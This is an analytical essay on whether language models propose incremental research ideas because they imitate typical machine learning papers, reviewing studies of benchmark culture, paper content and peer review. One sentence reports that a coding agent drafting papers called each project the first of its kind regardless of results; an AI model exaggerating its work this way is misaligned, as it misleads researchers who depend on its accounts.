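# Imitation of typical machine learning papers as a source of incremental AI research ideas

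## The argument and what it predicts

Machine learning researchers increasingly ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to propose research projects. A common complaint is that the proposals are modest, such as changing one part of a known method or combining two published techniques in the hope of a better score on a standard test. Some researchers argue that this happens because most machine learning papers are themselves small improvements on standard tests, and a system that learns by imitating text will imitate the typical paper. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, each of which could be false.

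In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) set up a controlled version of this situation. They started from a published paper and identified the four to eight earlier papers that most directly shaped its central idea. They then gave a large language model (LLM) only the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. In the prompt, they addressed the model as a research scientist, told it to look for gaps, and asked for "one coherent novel research idea" with a motivation and a feasible method. They left the published paper out of the prompt so that they could compare its idea with the model's.

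In a similar set-up, Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro combine the insights of two papers at a time. One of the resulting ideas was a change to the training of world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. Developers often penalise such a network for every wrong pixel in the images it predicts. The idea was to penalise it instead for differences in the features that make two images look alike. This is incremental because it changes one part of an existing method and keeps the same question and underlying assumptions. Incremental ideas can be useful, and the worry is mostly that there will be too many of them. *The Industrialization of Research*, a 2026 essay on AI-driven science, warns of a flood of incremental results while real changes of framework become rarer.

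### How a model learns, and what a benchmark is

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it on a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the piece that actually follows. The penalty is therefore large when the network gave that piece a very low probability.

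Suppose that papers with a certain opening continue in one way 60% of the time, in a second way 30% of the time and in a third way 10% of the time. A network that assigns those probabilities receives an average penalty of 0.90 (in natural logarithms). A network that assigns 90% to the most common continuation, 8% to the second and 2% to the third receives 1.21. Contrary to the popular picture, pretraining therefore pushes a network towards the right frequencies, including those of rare continuations, and not towards always returning the most likely one.

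Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. To use the judgments, they often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This adjustment depends on an answer's score rather than its frequency in the corpus, so a rare answer that scores well becomes more probable and a common one that scores badly becomes less probable.

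The standard tests in the argument are benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and datasets on which researchers score and rank methods, often on a public leaderboard. A state-of-the-art claim is a claim to have the best published score. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research challenges for AI agents, defends leaderboards as a way to compare methods objectively. Some researchers go further and use the scores to judge which idea was better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects pairs of competing ideas from leaderboards and counts the one with the higher score as the winner.

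### The argument in four steps

1. The commonest kind of machine learning paper is a benchmark improvement.
2. A model that learns by predicting text learns what is common in that text.
3. When someone asks it for a research idea, the model returns the common kind.
4. Later training does not correct this.

The claim that machine learning papers are incremental is about the modal paper, the most common kind, which may not resemble the average paper or the best one. Many researchers take the claim for granted. Raffel's *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* describes a field that expects most contributions to be incremental, and a cycle in which people submit mediocre results just to publish them. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a position paper, partly explains this by arguing that reviewers can reject an idea because it lacks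 large benchmark results. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has yet counted how many papers are incremental. A paper that reports a benchmark improvement also may not be incremental, since the improvement can come from a new way of thinking about the problem.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that models absorb the common view, though they write mainly about the natural sciences. They argue that publishing favors conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit prevailing theory, so a model that learns from the published record starts with the field's consensus as its prior. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes scientific training corpora as heavy on published articles, patents and reviews. Trehan and Chopra add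 that records of failed attempts are missing.

Bisht and colleagues illustrate the danger with Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That may be true, but Shechtman's fellow scientists were also hostile to the finding for years. Human researchers learn from the same typical papers and still write unusual ones. They can also draw on other sources, which Chen and colleagues say include tacit expertise, failed attempts, collaborators and reviewers' comments. The main question is whether a model can learn from text what people learn from these sources.

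Another version of the argument draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished normal science, done within an accepted framework, from the rare shifts that overturn one. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), training makes the existing framework more probable and never involves questioning it. *The Denario project* (2025), a paper on AI agents for research, includes a more hopeful reading of Kuhn, in which models may cross disciplinary boundaries, recover forgotten ideas and draw analogies that specialists miss.

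The best-known statement about what a model does when asked for an idea is by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. He holds that in discovery, as in art, people want the most interesting output and seldom the most likely one (Fortune, 2025), a view that goes back to his essay *The Einstein AI model*. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a related problem in programming. He said models kept misreading an unusual program of his because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy was talking about the models of 2025, and about reading unusual code, which is a different task from proposing an unusual idea.

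Neither remark accounts for the prompt. People rarely ask a model just to continue a text. They ask for something novel, or feasible, or worthy of a top conference, and this conditioning (context that changes which part of its learned distribution a model draws on) may move the output well away from the typical paper. A prompt may also make ideas more incremental. The one Chen and colleagues wrote requires a feasible method and confines the model to a few neighbouring papers, and an idea developed from six neighbouring papers will tend to stay close to them, whether a person or a model proposes it. So a modest proposal is by itself weak evidence that training on the literature made the model's ideas modest.

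Bisht and colleagues think post-training makes matters worse, because the people whose preferences shape the model formed those preferences on the same literature. They also think critic agents that re-rank a model's ideas do not help, because a critic can only reorder ideas the model has already produced. Scale does not help either, in their view, since a larger model that learns the same consensus would probably produce similar ideas more fluently.

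Training on checked outcomes seems the natural alternative to imitation, but it is hard to apply to open-ended research. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that someone must choose a direction in such research before there is any objective to check. Machine learning falls between open-ended research and mathematics. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous discovery is more tractable in mathematics, where a proof assistant can verify a result within seconds. Many machine learning experiments also return a score fairly quickly, but the score evaluates the method, not the choice of question. A model that learned from leaderboards which of two ideas wins might therefore learn only to prefer the one with the better score.

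Evidence on the first two steps comes from content analyses of papers, studies of reviewing, the record of unpublished work, citation statistics and the histories of landmark papers. These sources show what the literature contains and so what a model could learn from it. Theory about when imitation can exceed its source is relevant to the third step, as are comparisons of AI ideas with human papers, including *IdeaTaste* (2026), which uses what researchers later published. Training experiments are relevant to the fourth.

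### Three ways a model's ideas can relate to the literature

Suppose 60% of the papers in a literature are incremental, 30% are moderate and 10% are ambitious. Suppose also that a model generates a large number of ideas, which are sorted into the same three categories. The mix of its ideas could relate to the mix of papers in three ways.

| | Incremental | Moderate | Ambitious | Supporting observation |
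|---|---|---|---|---|
| The literature | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Mode copying | 100% | 0% | 0% | The literature's commonest kind crowds out the rest |
| Distribution matching | 60% | 30% | 10% | Each kind turns up about as often as in the literature |
| Systematic shift | 20% | 20% | 60% | A kind that is rare in the literature dominates |

When people say that models imitate the typical paper, most mean mode copying. Mode copying can be partial, and its extent depends largely on temperature, a sampling setting whose low values make a model choose its likeliest outputs more often. If temperature acted directly on kinds of paper, a setting of 0.5 would square each share and rescale, so shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. Temperature actually acts on pieces of text, so this example shows only the direction of the effect. Chen and colleagues ran the open-weight models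 they hosted themselves at 0.6 and a GPT model at 1.0.

Under distribution matching, six in ten of the model's ideas would still be modest, but that would be no more than in the field as a whole, and the remedy would be to ask the model for more ideas. A systematic shift is harder for the argument to explain. If a model mostly proposes a kind of idea that few researchers write about, it cannot be copying the most common kind of paper, and the cause must be something else, perhaps post-training or the prompt. Such a model might still be narrow, because its ideas could mostly be of that one rare kind.

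Telling these three apart takes many ideas, because a single incremental proposal fits all of them. Even under distribution matching, a set of ten ideas has a 35% chance of containing no ambitious one, and it takes 29 ideas to bring that chance below 5%. Total variation distance, the share of one distribution that would have to move to make it equal to another, is 0 for distribution matching, 0.4 for mode copying and 0.5 for the shift in the table. A large distance therefore shows that a model departs from the literature, but not whether it departs towards the most common kind of idea or away from it.

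A better test for mode copying is to ask models for ideas in different subfields. If models copy the mode, they should mostly propose theorems in a subfield where the most common kind of paper proves a theorem. The result also depends on which papers the models are compared with. Models learn from preprints, textbooks, blog posts and forum threads, but researchers usually compare them with papers from leading venues, so a model could match its training data and still look different from those papers.

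### Ambition, novelty, quality and presentation

The shares in the table describe ambition, meaning how much of a field's questions and assumptions an idea would change if it worked. Experimenters often measure novelty instead, meaning whether anyone has done the thing before. Swapping the penalty in a world model may be entirely new and still change none of the field's questions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) calls the extreme case "superficially novel but trivial". *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) separates the two in citation data, with one measure for how unusual a paper's combination of earlier knowledge is and another for how far the paper displaces the dominant ideas.

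Quality is also distinct from ambition, because an idea can be sound or unsound however ambitious it is. MLRC-Bench accordingly assesses novelty and effectiveness separately. Trehan and Chopra object to using citation counts to judge quality because the counts arrive years late and track the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of venues and network effects more than the research itself.

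Papers in this literature use "research taste" in different senses. Trehan and Chopra use it to mean choosing between possible next directions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* splits it into judging ideas and proposing them. Chen and colleagues use it for the kinds of problem and contribution that a source tends to produce across many comparable requests, and they point out that a single idea may look novel and coherent even when the whole set is narrow. Their labels record what sort of gap motivates an idea and what sort of method addresses it, but not how ambitious the idea is.

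A paper's presentation can make its idea look more or less incremental than it is. Authors may introduce a deep idea with a table of benchmark scores because reviewers expect one, or they may present a small idea as a breakthrough. Models can exaggerate too. In the pipeline that Trehan and Chopra built for *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the coding agent that drafted the papers would call a project the first of its kind regardless of the results. Any person or model that sorts ideas by their wording therefore risks misjudging them.

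## What kinds of paper the machine learning literature contains

The claim that machine learning papers are mostly benchmark improvements can mean that most papers report a benchmark score, that most mainly aim to improve one, or that most are unambitious. People often confuse these claims, but a paper that reports scores can be mainly about a new theory, and a benchmark improvement need not be incremental. The imitation argument depends on the claim about ambition, which has the least evidence.

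### How many papers report a score

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, added new values as they found them, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

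Performance was praised most often, in 96% of the 100 papers. Generalization (working beyond the original data or setting) appeared in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. At least 65 papers therefore praised both novelty and building on past work. Influential papers usually present their work as new but based on earlier research, a description that fits small and large changes equally well.

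Two annotators independently read 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87.0% of their decisions about which values were present, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The gap probably arises because the scheme had 75 possible values and most sentences express few of them, so two readers will often agree by leaving a value unmarked. They agreed much more closely on how the values ranked across the whole sample (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the label on any particular paper.

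These results make it very likely that most influential papers report some measure of performance. They are weaker evidence about the typical paper, because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers, on the grounds that these shape the field's values. They also counted a paper under performance if it presented performance as desirable, even when performance was not its main concern. And if 96% of the most influential papers appeal to performance, that appeal cannot distinguish major papers from minor ones.

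More recently, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the approach to other parts of computer science. Three researchers read 100 abstracts and reduced the list to ten values, again including performance and novelty, with the aim of having software do the labelling. Birhane and colleagues had been sceptical of automatic labelling. When they tried keyword searches and simple classifiers on the papers in their own study, the software missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot. Language models may label papers better than those classifiers, but the warning still applies to most of the large recent counts, which rely on automatic labels.

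### How many papers are chiefly about improving one

The best available figure comes from Oh (2026), in *Position*, an ICML paper about claims of superiority that go beyond their evidence. Oh used keyword matching, without human coders, to search the abstracts of accepted papers at six conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants.

| Conference | Main subject | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
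| ICML | Machine learning | 22.3% | 20.7% | 23.4% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 28.6% | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 36.8% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 53.3% | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| ACL | Language processing | 32.7% | 27.8% | 19.7% |

Across the six conferences combined, the share of abstracts that used the phrase fell from 33% of 8,576 papers in 2021 to 29% of 20,610 papers in 2025. A majority of abstracts used the phrase only at CVPR in 2021 and 2022.

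The count could be too high or too low. Oh points out that it misses authors who write that their model "achieves the best performance" instead. It also misses papers that are mainly about raising a score but don't claim this in the abstract. It wrongly includes abstracts that use the phrase for something else, such as to report that state-of-the-art models fail at some task. Still, the figures don't support the claim that most papers are mainly about getting the best score, and they suggest that the share depends heavily on the subfield. A model that copied the most common kind of paper might propose trying to beat the best score in computer vision in 2021 and something else in language processing in 2025.

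When authors do claim a record, the margin is often small. Oh took the top models, usually 20, from each of ten public leaderboards. For every pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also led by more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and kept its lead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. Depending on the leaderboard, that model failed at least one check in 39% to 75% of pairs. The gap between first and second place ranged from 0.08% to 1.87%. This is decent evidence that progress near the top of leaderboards comes in small steps, but not that the ideas behind the steps were small, because a new approach may at first only just match a mature one.

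Many papers don't try to improve a score. *IdeaTaste* labelled 2026 papers by the contribution stated in the abstract: a method, an empirical analysis, an artifact such as a dataset or tool, a position, or a theory. Chen and colleagues used different categories and found that human-written papers vary widely in how they frame a research gap and build a contribution.

Some papers introduce benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that their share rose among papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, with faster growth after 2022. These papers are part of benchmark culture, but they contribute a new test and need not improve results on an existing one.

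Position papers, which argue for a view about the field, are far rarer. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) collected every accessible submission to those tracks and found 113 accepted papers. Oh counts more than 9,000 accepted papers at the two conferences in 2025, so position papers make up about 1%, or slightly more if some were inaccessible. A model that mostly proposes new methods and almost never argues about where the field should go can't be distinguished from the literature on that basis alone.

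### How far research concentrates on a few datasets

A narrower complaint is that researchers keep returning to the same few tests. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured this with data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. Its analysis of concentration covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis and facial recognition.

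For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, one of which accounts for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. With their correction for small samples, its coefficient is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. Using a statistical model that held the size and age of tasks constant, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was clearly weaker in language processing.

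Researchers also often tested their work on datasets built for other tasks. In more than half of the computer vision communities, such datasets made up at least 71.9% of dataset use. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded use.

The website's users and automatic searches produced the classification, and Koch and colleagues cleaned it with rules and some hand annotation. They dropped cases where a paper and a dataset shared no task, and their checks suggested that the papers missing from the site tended to have little impact. But the sample contains only papers that use datasets, so it cannot show how common such papers are in the field. Koch and colleagues also see sound reasons for some concentration, since a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and large datasets are expensive to build.

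Their data end in June 2021, and newer counts from single subfields are mixed. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 73 papers on a technique that balances imbalanced datasets by creating artificial examples of the rarer class. Half of all dataset uses in those papers come from 41 of 491 families of related datasets, and about half the papers use some version of ecoli, a small dataset. But 552 of the 775 individual datasets appear in only one paper each.

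Research on geospatial models, which learn from data such as satellite images, relies much less on a core set of benchmarks. According to *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. With so few shared tests, it is hard to tell which model is best, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that papers rely too heavily on the same few benchmarks.

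Use of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled images, also seems to be declining. It peaked in 2022, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling*, so the concentration of 2020 may not describe the papers of 2026. Concentration also doesn't measure ambition, since researchers can test a radical idea and a trivial one on the same dataset.

### How benchmarks came to organise the field

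Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews, archives and publication counts to make the strongest historical case that benchmarks lead to cautious research. In their account, American funders lost patience in the 1980s with an AI field that had many theories and few results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a competition in which teams would build speech recognition systems and the agency would score them on unseen recordings. The best team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

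At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled the argument. The benchmark settled it in favor of the unfashionable approach, which is the opposite of what critics of benchmarks fear.

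Koch and Peterson think the effect changed later. In the 1990s and 2000s, computing power was scarce and several families of methods were competitive. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. From 2013 the number of publications on deep learning (large neural networks with many layers) grew rapidly, while the number on other methods stayed flat, so their share of the growing field fell. Koch and Peterson argue that when a field judges significance by the best score, the safest career move is to start from the current leader and change it slightly. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this argument in a wider critique.

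The counts show that researchers converged on one family of methods, but not that their papers became more timid. Koch and Peterson infer the timidity from the incentives, which is reasonable, but they also blame cheap computing, large datasets and the growing role of technology companies. Convergence could equally mean that researchers moved to what worked. Researchers also had plenty of room to be ambitious within deep learning. AlexNet, by Koch and Peterson's account, was close in design to a network from 1989, and it was important because it showed how much could be gained from scale.

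The complaint is also older than deep learning. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) criticised a "hyper-focus" on benchmark datasets and quoted a journal editor's 1992 complaint about accuracy scores on standard datasets with no regard for any larger task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is more favourable. It notes that statisticians would have kept test data locked away, whereas machine learning researchers put theirs online for anyone to use, and the benchmarks still drove progress.

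### Whether most papers are unambitious

None of these studies graded papers by ambition. The closest recent work offers weak evidence against the claim that most papers are unambitious. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) tagged papers from several machine learning conferences with the patterns of thought behind them, and a paper could have several tags. The tag "Audit and Pivot an Assumption" applied to 56.2% of ICML papers and 52.4% of the other papers in the sample. An incremental idea leaves existing assumptions in place, so at face value more than half of these papers are not incremental.

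I would not take it at face value, and neither should anyone who has read many introductions to machine learning papers.

The tag applies to a pattern "in any role", so auditing an assumption may be a minor part of a tagged paper. Assumptions also vary in importance. The tag could cover dropping the belief that a network with more adjustable values than training examples must generalise badly, which would change how a whole field thinks, or dropping the belief that every layer needs the same learning rate, which would change a line of code. Authors may also present a small adjustment as overturning an assumption.

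Settling the matter would require readers to grade a random sample of papers, including rejected ones, for ambition and to report how often they agreed. They would probably disagree often, since Birhane and colleagues reached modest agreement on the simpler question of which values a paper praises.

### What text a model learns from

These studies all describe papers, mostly accepted ones, which make up only part of a language model's training text. No developer publishes the full mix of training text for a frontier model, so nobody outside the companies can say which kind of machine learning text is most common in it.

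Conference papers are probably a small part of even the scientific text. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) draws on 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024 and about 2.8 million papers from arXiv, an open repository of preprints from many sciences. Rejected work is public too. Of the 191 position papers in the study of the 2025 tracks, 78 were rejected papers that anyone could read on OpenReview, which hosts submissions and their reviews. If rejected papers are weaker on average, the text may be less ambitious than the accepted literature.

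Repetition probably shifts the balance towards ambitious work, because textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts repeatedly discuss a small number of important papers. To take invented numbers, suppose a field produces 900 modest papers and 100 ambitious ones, and that two other documents discuss each modest paper while fifty discuss each ambitious one. Counting the papers themselves, there would be 2,700 documents about modest work and 5,100 about ambitious work, so the ambitious tenth of the papers would account for 65% of the documents.

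Most textbook accounts, though, explain an idea after it has succeeded, whereas an abstract presents it while the outcome is still in doubt. A request for a research idea with a motivation and a method resembles an abstract more than a textbook chapter, so preprints may influence a model's answer more than their share of the training text would suggest. If so, the studies of conference papers are a fair, if rough, guide to what the model imitates.

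Recent papers also make up a disproportionate share of the literature. Of the roughly 66,000 papers that Oh counts at the six conferences from 2021 to 2025, 31% appeared in 2025. A few developers of smaller open models release their training text. A researcher could classify the machine learning documents in it, weight them by length and repetition, and compare the resulting mix with the ideas those models propose.

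## Reviewing and careers: what gets a paper accepted

Koch and Peterson inferred from researchers' incentives that benchmarks had made the field more cautious. Those incentives come mostly from peer review, in which other researchers judge papers submitted to a conference, and from the jobs that accepted papers help people get. Reviewers therefore influence both the papers a model learns from and the projects researchers are willing to start.

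Suppose a doctoral student has time for one large project. She could try to raise the best score on a popular image recognition benchmark by half a point, or she could study why image classifiers make more mistakes on photographs from a new camera, a question assumed here to have no benchmark yet. She chooses the second and submits a paper to a leading conference. Several reviewers, usually three or more, score the paper and comment on it. After she replies, an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a group of submissions) recommends whether to accept it.

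### Two committees, the same papers

Whether a paper gets accepted depends partly on who reviews it. NeurIPS has run the same experiment twice to measure how much. The 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently, and they describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it with more papers and did not tell the committees which papers had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

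| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers the first one accepted. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of the rest.

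Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the disputed papers and got answers on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The committees agreed least on which papers to honour with a talk or a special mention. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common.

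ICLR, another leading conference, publishes its reviews and rejected submissions, so outsiders can estimate how consistent its decisions are. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated a second committee for ICLR papers. With three reviewers per paper, its estimate of disagreement for 2021 matched the disagreement at NeurIPS. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found slightly more consistency, estimating the reproducibility of ICLR's 2020 decisions at 66%, which is high for a conference that accepted 26.5% of papers.

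Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as *y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ, where *f*ᵢ is the judgment that all the paper's reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After harshness was removed, shared judgment explained only about half of the remaining variance (1.28 out of 2.55), and personal opinion explained the rest.

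On the 2014 review form, reviewers had to choose whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall quality scores. Part of the gap arises because a choice between two options carries less information than a ten-point score. Even so, reviewers seem to agree less about whether a paper is incremental than about whether it is good, which would make incremental papers hard to count reliably.

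### Whether reviewers recognise influential work

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with the logarithm of citation counts, which kept a few very famous papers from dominating. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to the question about impact correlated slightly better, at 0.16. Among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation for quality scores was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones.

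The near-zero correlation probably understates how well reviewers judged papers. Nearly all accepted papers had fairly high scores, and correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers only part of the range. An area chair may also have accepted a low-scoring paper because it had some unusual merit. Citations are a flawed measure too, partly because acceptance makes a paper more visible. Still, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, and reviewers initially rejected some now-famous papers.

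*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reaches a similar result for ICLR, measuring how much a paper disrupted later research rather than how often it was cited. Papers with low and high reviewer scores had nearly identical distributions on this measure. The analysis can't follow the 71% of rejected papers that disappeared from the scholarly record. Cortes and Lawrence failed to find 46% of the rejected papers in their study, though searches like these can miss papers whose titles changed.

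Authors are not reliable judges of their papers either. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran in 2021, the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only roughly a quarter were accepted. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

An unlucky choice of reviewers can get a paper with a benchmark improvement rejected as easily as one on a new question, so this kind of noise is not the same as a preference for modest papers. Finding a preference requires looking at the reasons reviewers give and at which papers they reject.

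### Why a higher score is easier to defend

Many decisions are close enough that the arguments matter. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined 27,142 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 and placed 10,416 of them, or 38%, in a band around the point where acceptance and rejection are equally likely. Scores still mattered within the band, where the chance of acceptance ranged from about 12% to 86%, but the area chair often had to decide between reviewers who could each defend their position.

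The student's choice of project could hurt her in review. If she had raised a benchmark score, a hesitant reviewer could compare her number with the previous best in a few minutes. Since she is asking a new question, the reviewer has to decide whether the question matters, whether anyone has asked it before, and whether her test measures the right thing. An area chair who wants to accept the paper has to argue these points without a number that everyone already accepts.

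Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewers in natural language processing (NLP) have a poorly defined task, which forces them to compare very different kinds of paper, and that they fall back on shortcuts. One "easy heuristic" is to check whether a paper beats the state of the art. *LazyReview* (2025) calls such habits lazy thinking and provides a dataset of reviews for detecting them.

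A checklist in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) summarises what reviewers praised and criticised in a set of past reviews. It lists a clear improvement over state-of-the-art methods as a good sign, which supports the complaint about benchmarks. But it also lists being first to tackle a problem as a main reason for acceptance, and a perceived lack of novelty as one of the most common reasons for rejection. Another good sign is addressing a "recognized" challenge, and a new question is usually not recognised yet. The checklist is based on what reviewers wrote, and nobody used it to test what caused their decisions.

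The statistical studies of ICLR don't isolate the effect either. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that the overall rating correlates most strongly with the contribution score, followed by the soundness score. Reviewers could give a high contribution score to a new question or to a new record, so the correlation doesn't separate the two. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) finds that factors other than novelty, such as presentation and exchanges between authors and reviewers, also affect acceptance.

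*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) analysed reviews of 182 ICLR papers and found that reviewers checked authors' claims of novelty against earlier work instead of accepting them. The sample deliberately favours papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, so it shows how reviewers argue about novelty but not how often. A claim to be first can fail because of one similar paper that the student missed, while her rival's half-point improvement can pass the same check even if it is tiny.

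Acceptance also depends on a paper's topic. According to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), among papers with an average score of about 5.5, those in topics with high acceptance rates were 21 percentage points more likely to get in than those in topics with low rates. Some of that gap may be chance, because picking out the topics with extreme rates exaggerates the difference.

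The belief that reviewers reject papers for lacking state-of-the-art results rests mostly on testimony. In LMU Munich's *Comment 265*, one of many anonymous remarks collected for a 2022 panel on reviewing, a researcher advises anyone who wants to get into a language processing conference to use the latest neural models and "propose state of the art results". In *Comment 149*, another complains that reviewers focus on the last six months of incremental advances. People with grievances are more likely to leave such comments, so the comments don't show how common the problem is. A direct test would compare acceptance rates for a sample of ICLR submissions that did and didn't claim state-of-the-art results, among papers with similar soundness scores and topics, but there seems to be no published study of this kind.

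Reviewers also have good reason to consider benchmark scores. A shared benchmark makes claims comparable, and it lets an unknown student show that her method works without asking reviewers to trust her judgment about what matters. Researchers who built statistical speech recognisers in the 1980s won their argument with linguists this way. Reviewers who ignored scores might rely more on fashion or on an author's polish, even where the conference hides authors' names. Scores offer only partial protection, though, because many leaderboard leads are too small or uneven to settle which method is better, as Oh found, and matching the best score can require computing power that an unknown student does not have.

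### What conferences tell their reviewers

The main conferences now discourage reviewers from rejecting a paper because it doesn't beat the best published score. In its 2026 guide, ICLR tells reviewers that such a paper can still be valuable and that its score alone does not justify rejection. ICML gives no such rule in its 2026 instructions, but it asks reviewers to be open-minded and to adopt "broad definitions of significance and originality". It also tells them that a paper can be sound even if its contribution is incremental. Its rating scale still lists limited evaluation as a weakness, and that weakness is harder to avoid when no standard evaluation exists.

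In its 2014 instructions, which Cortes and Lawrence reprint, NeurIPS asked whether a paper would "advance the state of the art in a demonstrable way". In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS uses almost the same words but asks whether the work advances understanding or knowledge, and adds that a theory paper need not outperform the best methods. Authors can now also submit under the heading "Concept & Feasibility", for a highly novel idea that one paper cannot fully validate, or under "Negative Results". The student might benefit from "Concept & Feasibility", but NeurIPS sets a high bar for both headings and still expects strong support for the claims. It is too early to tell whether the headings change how reviewers treat ambitious papers.

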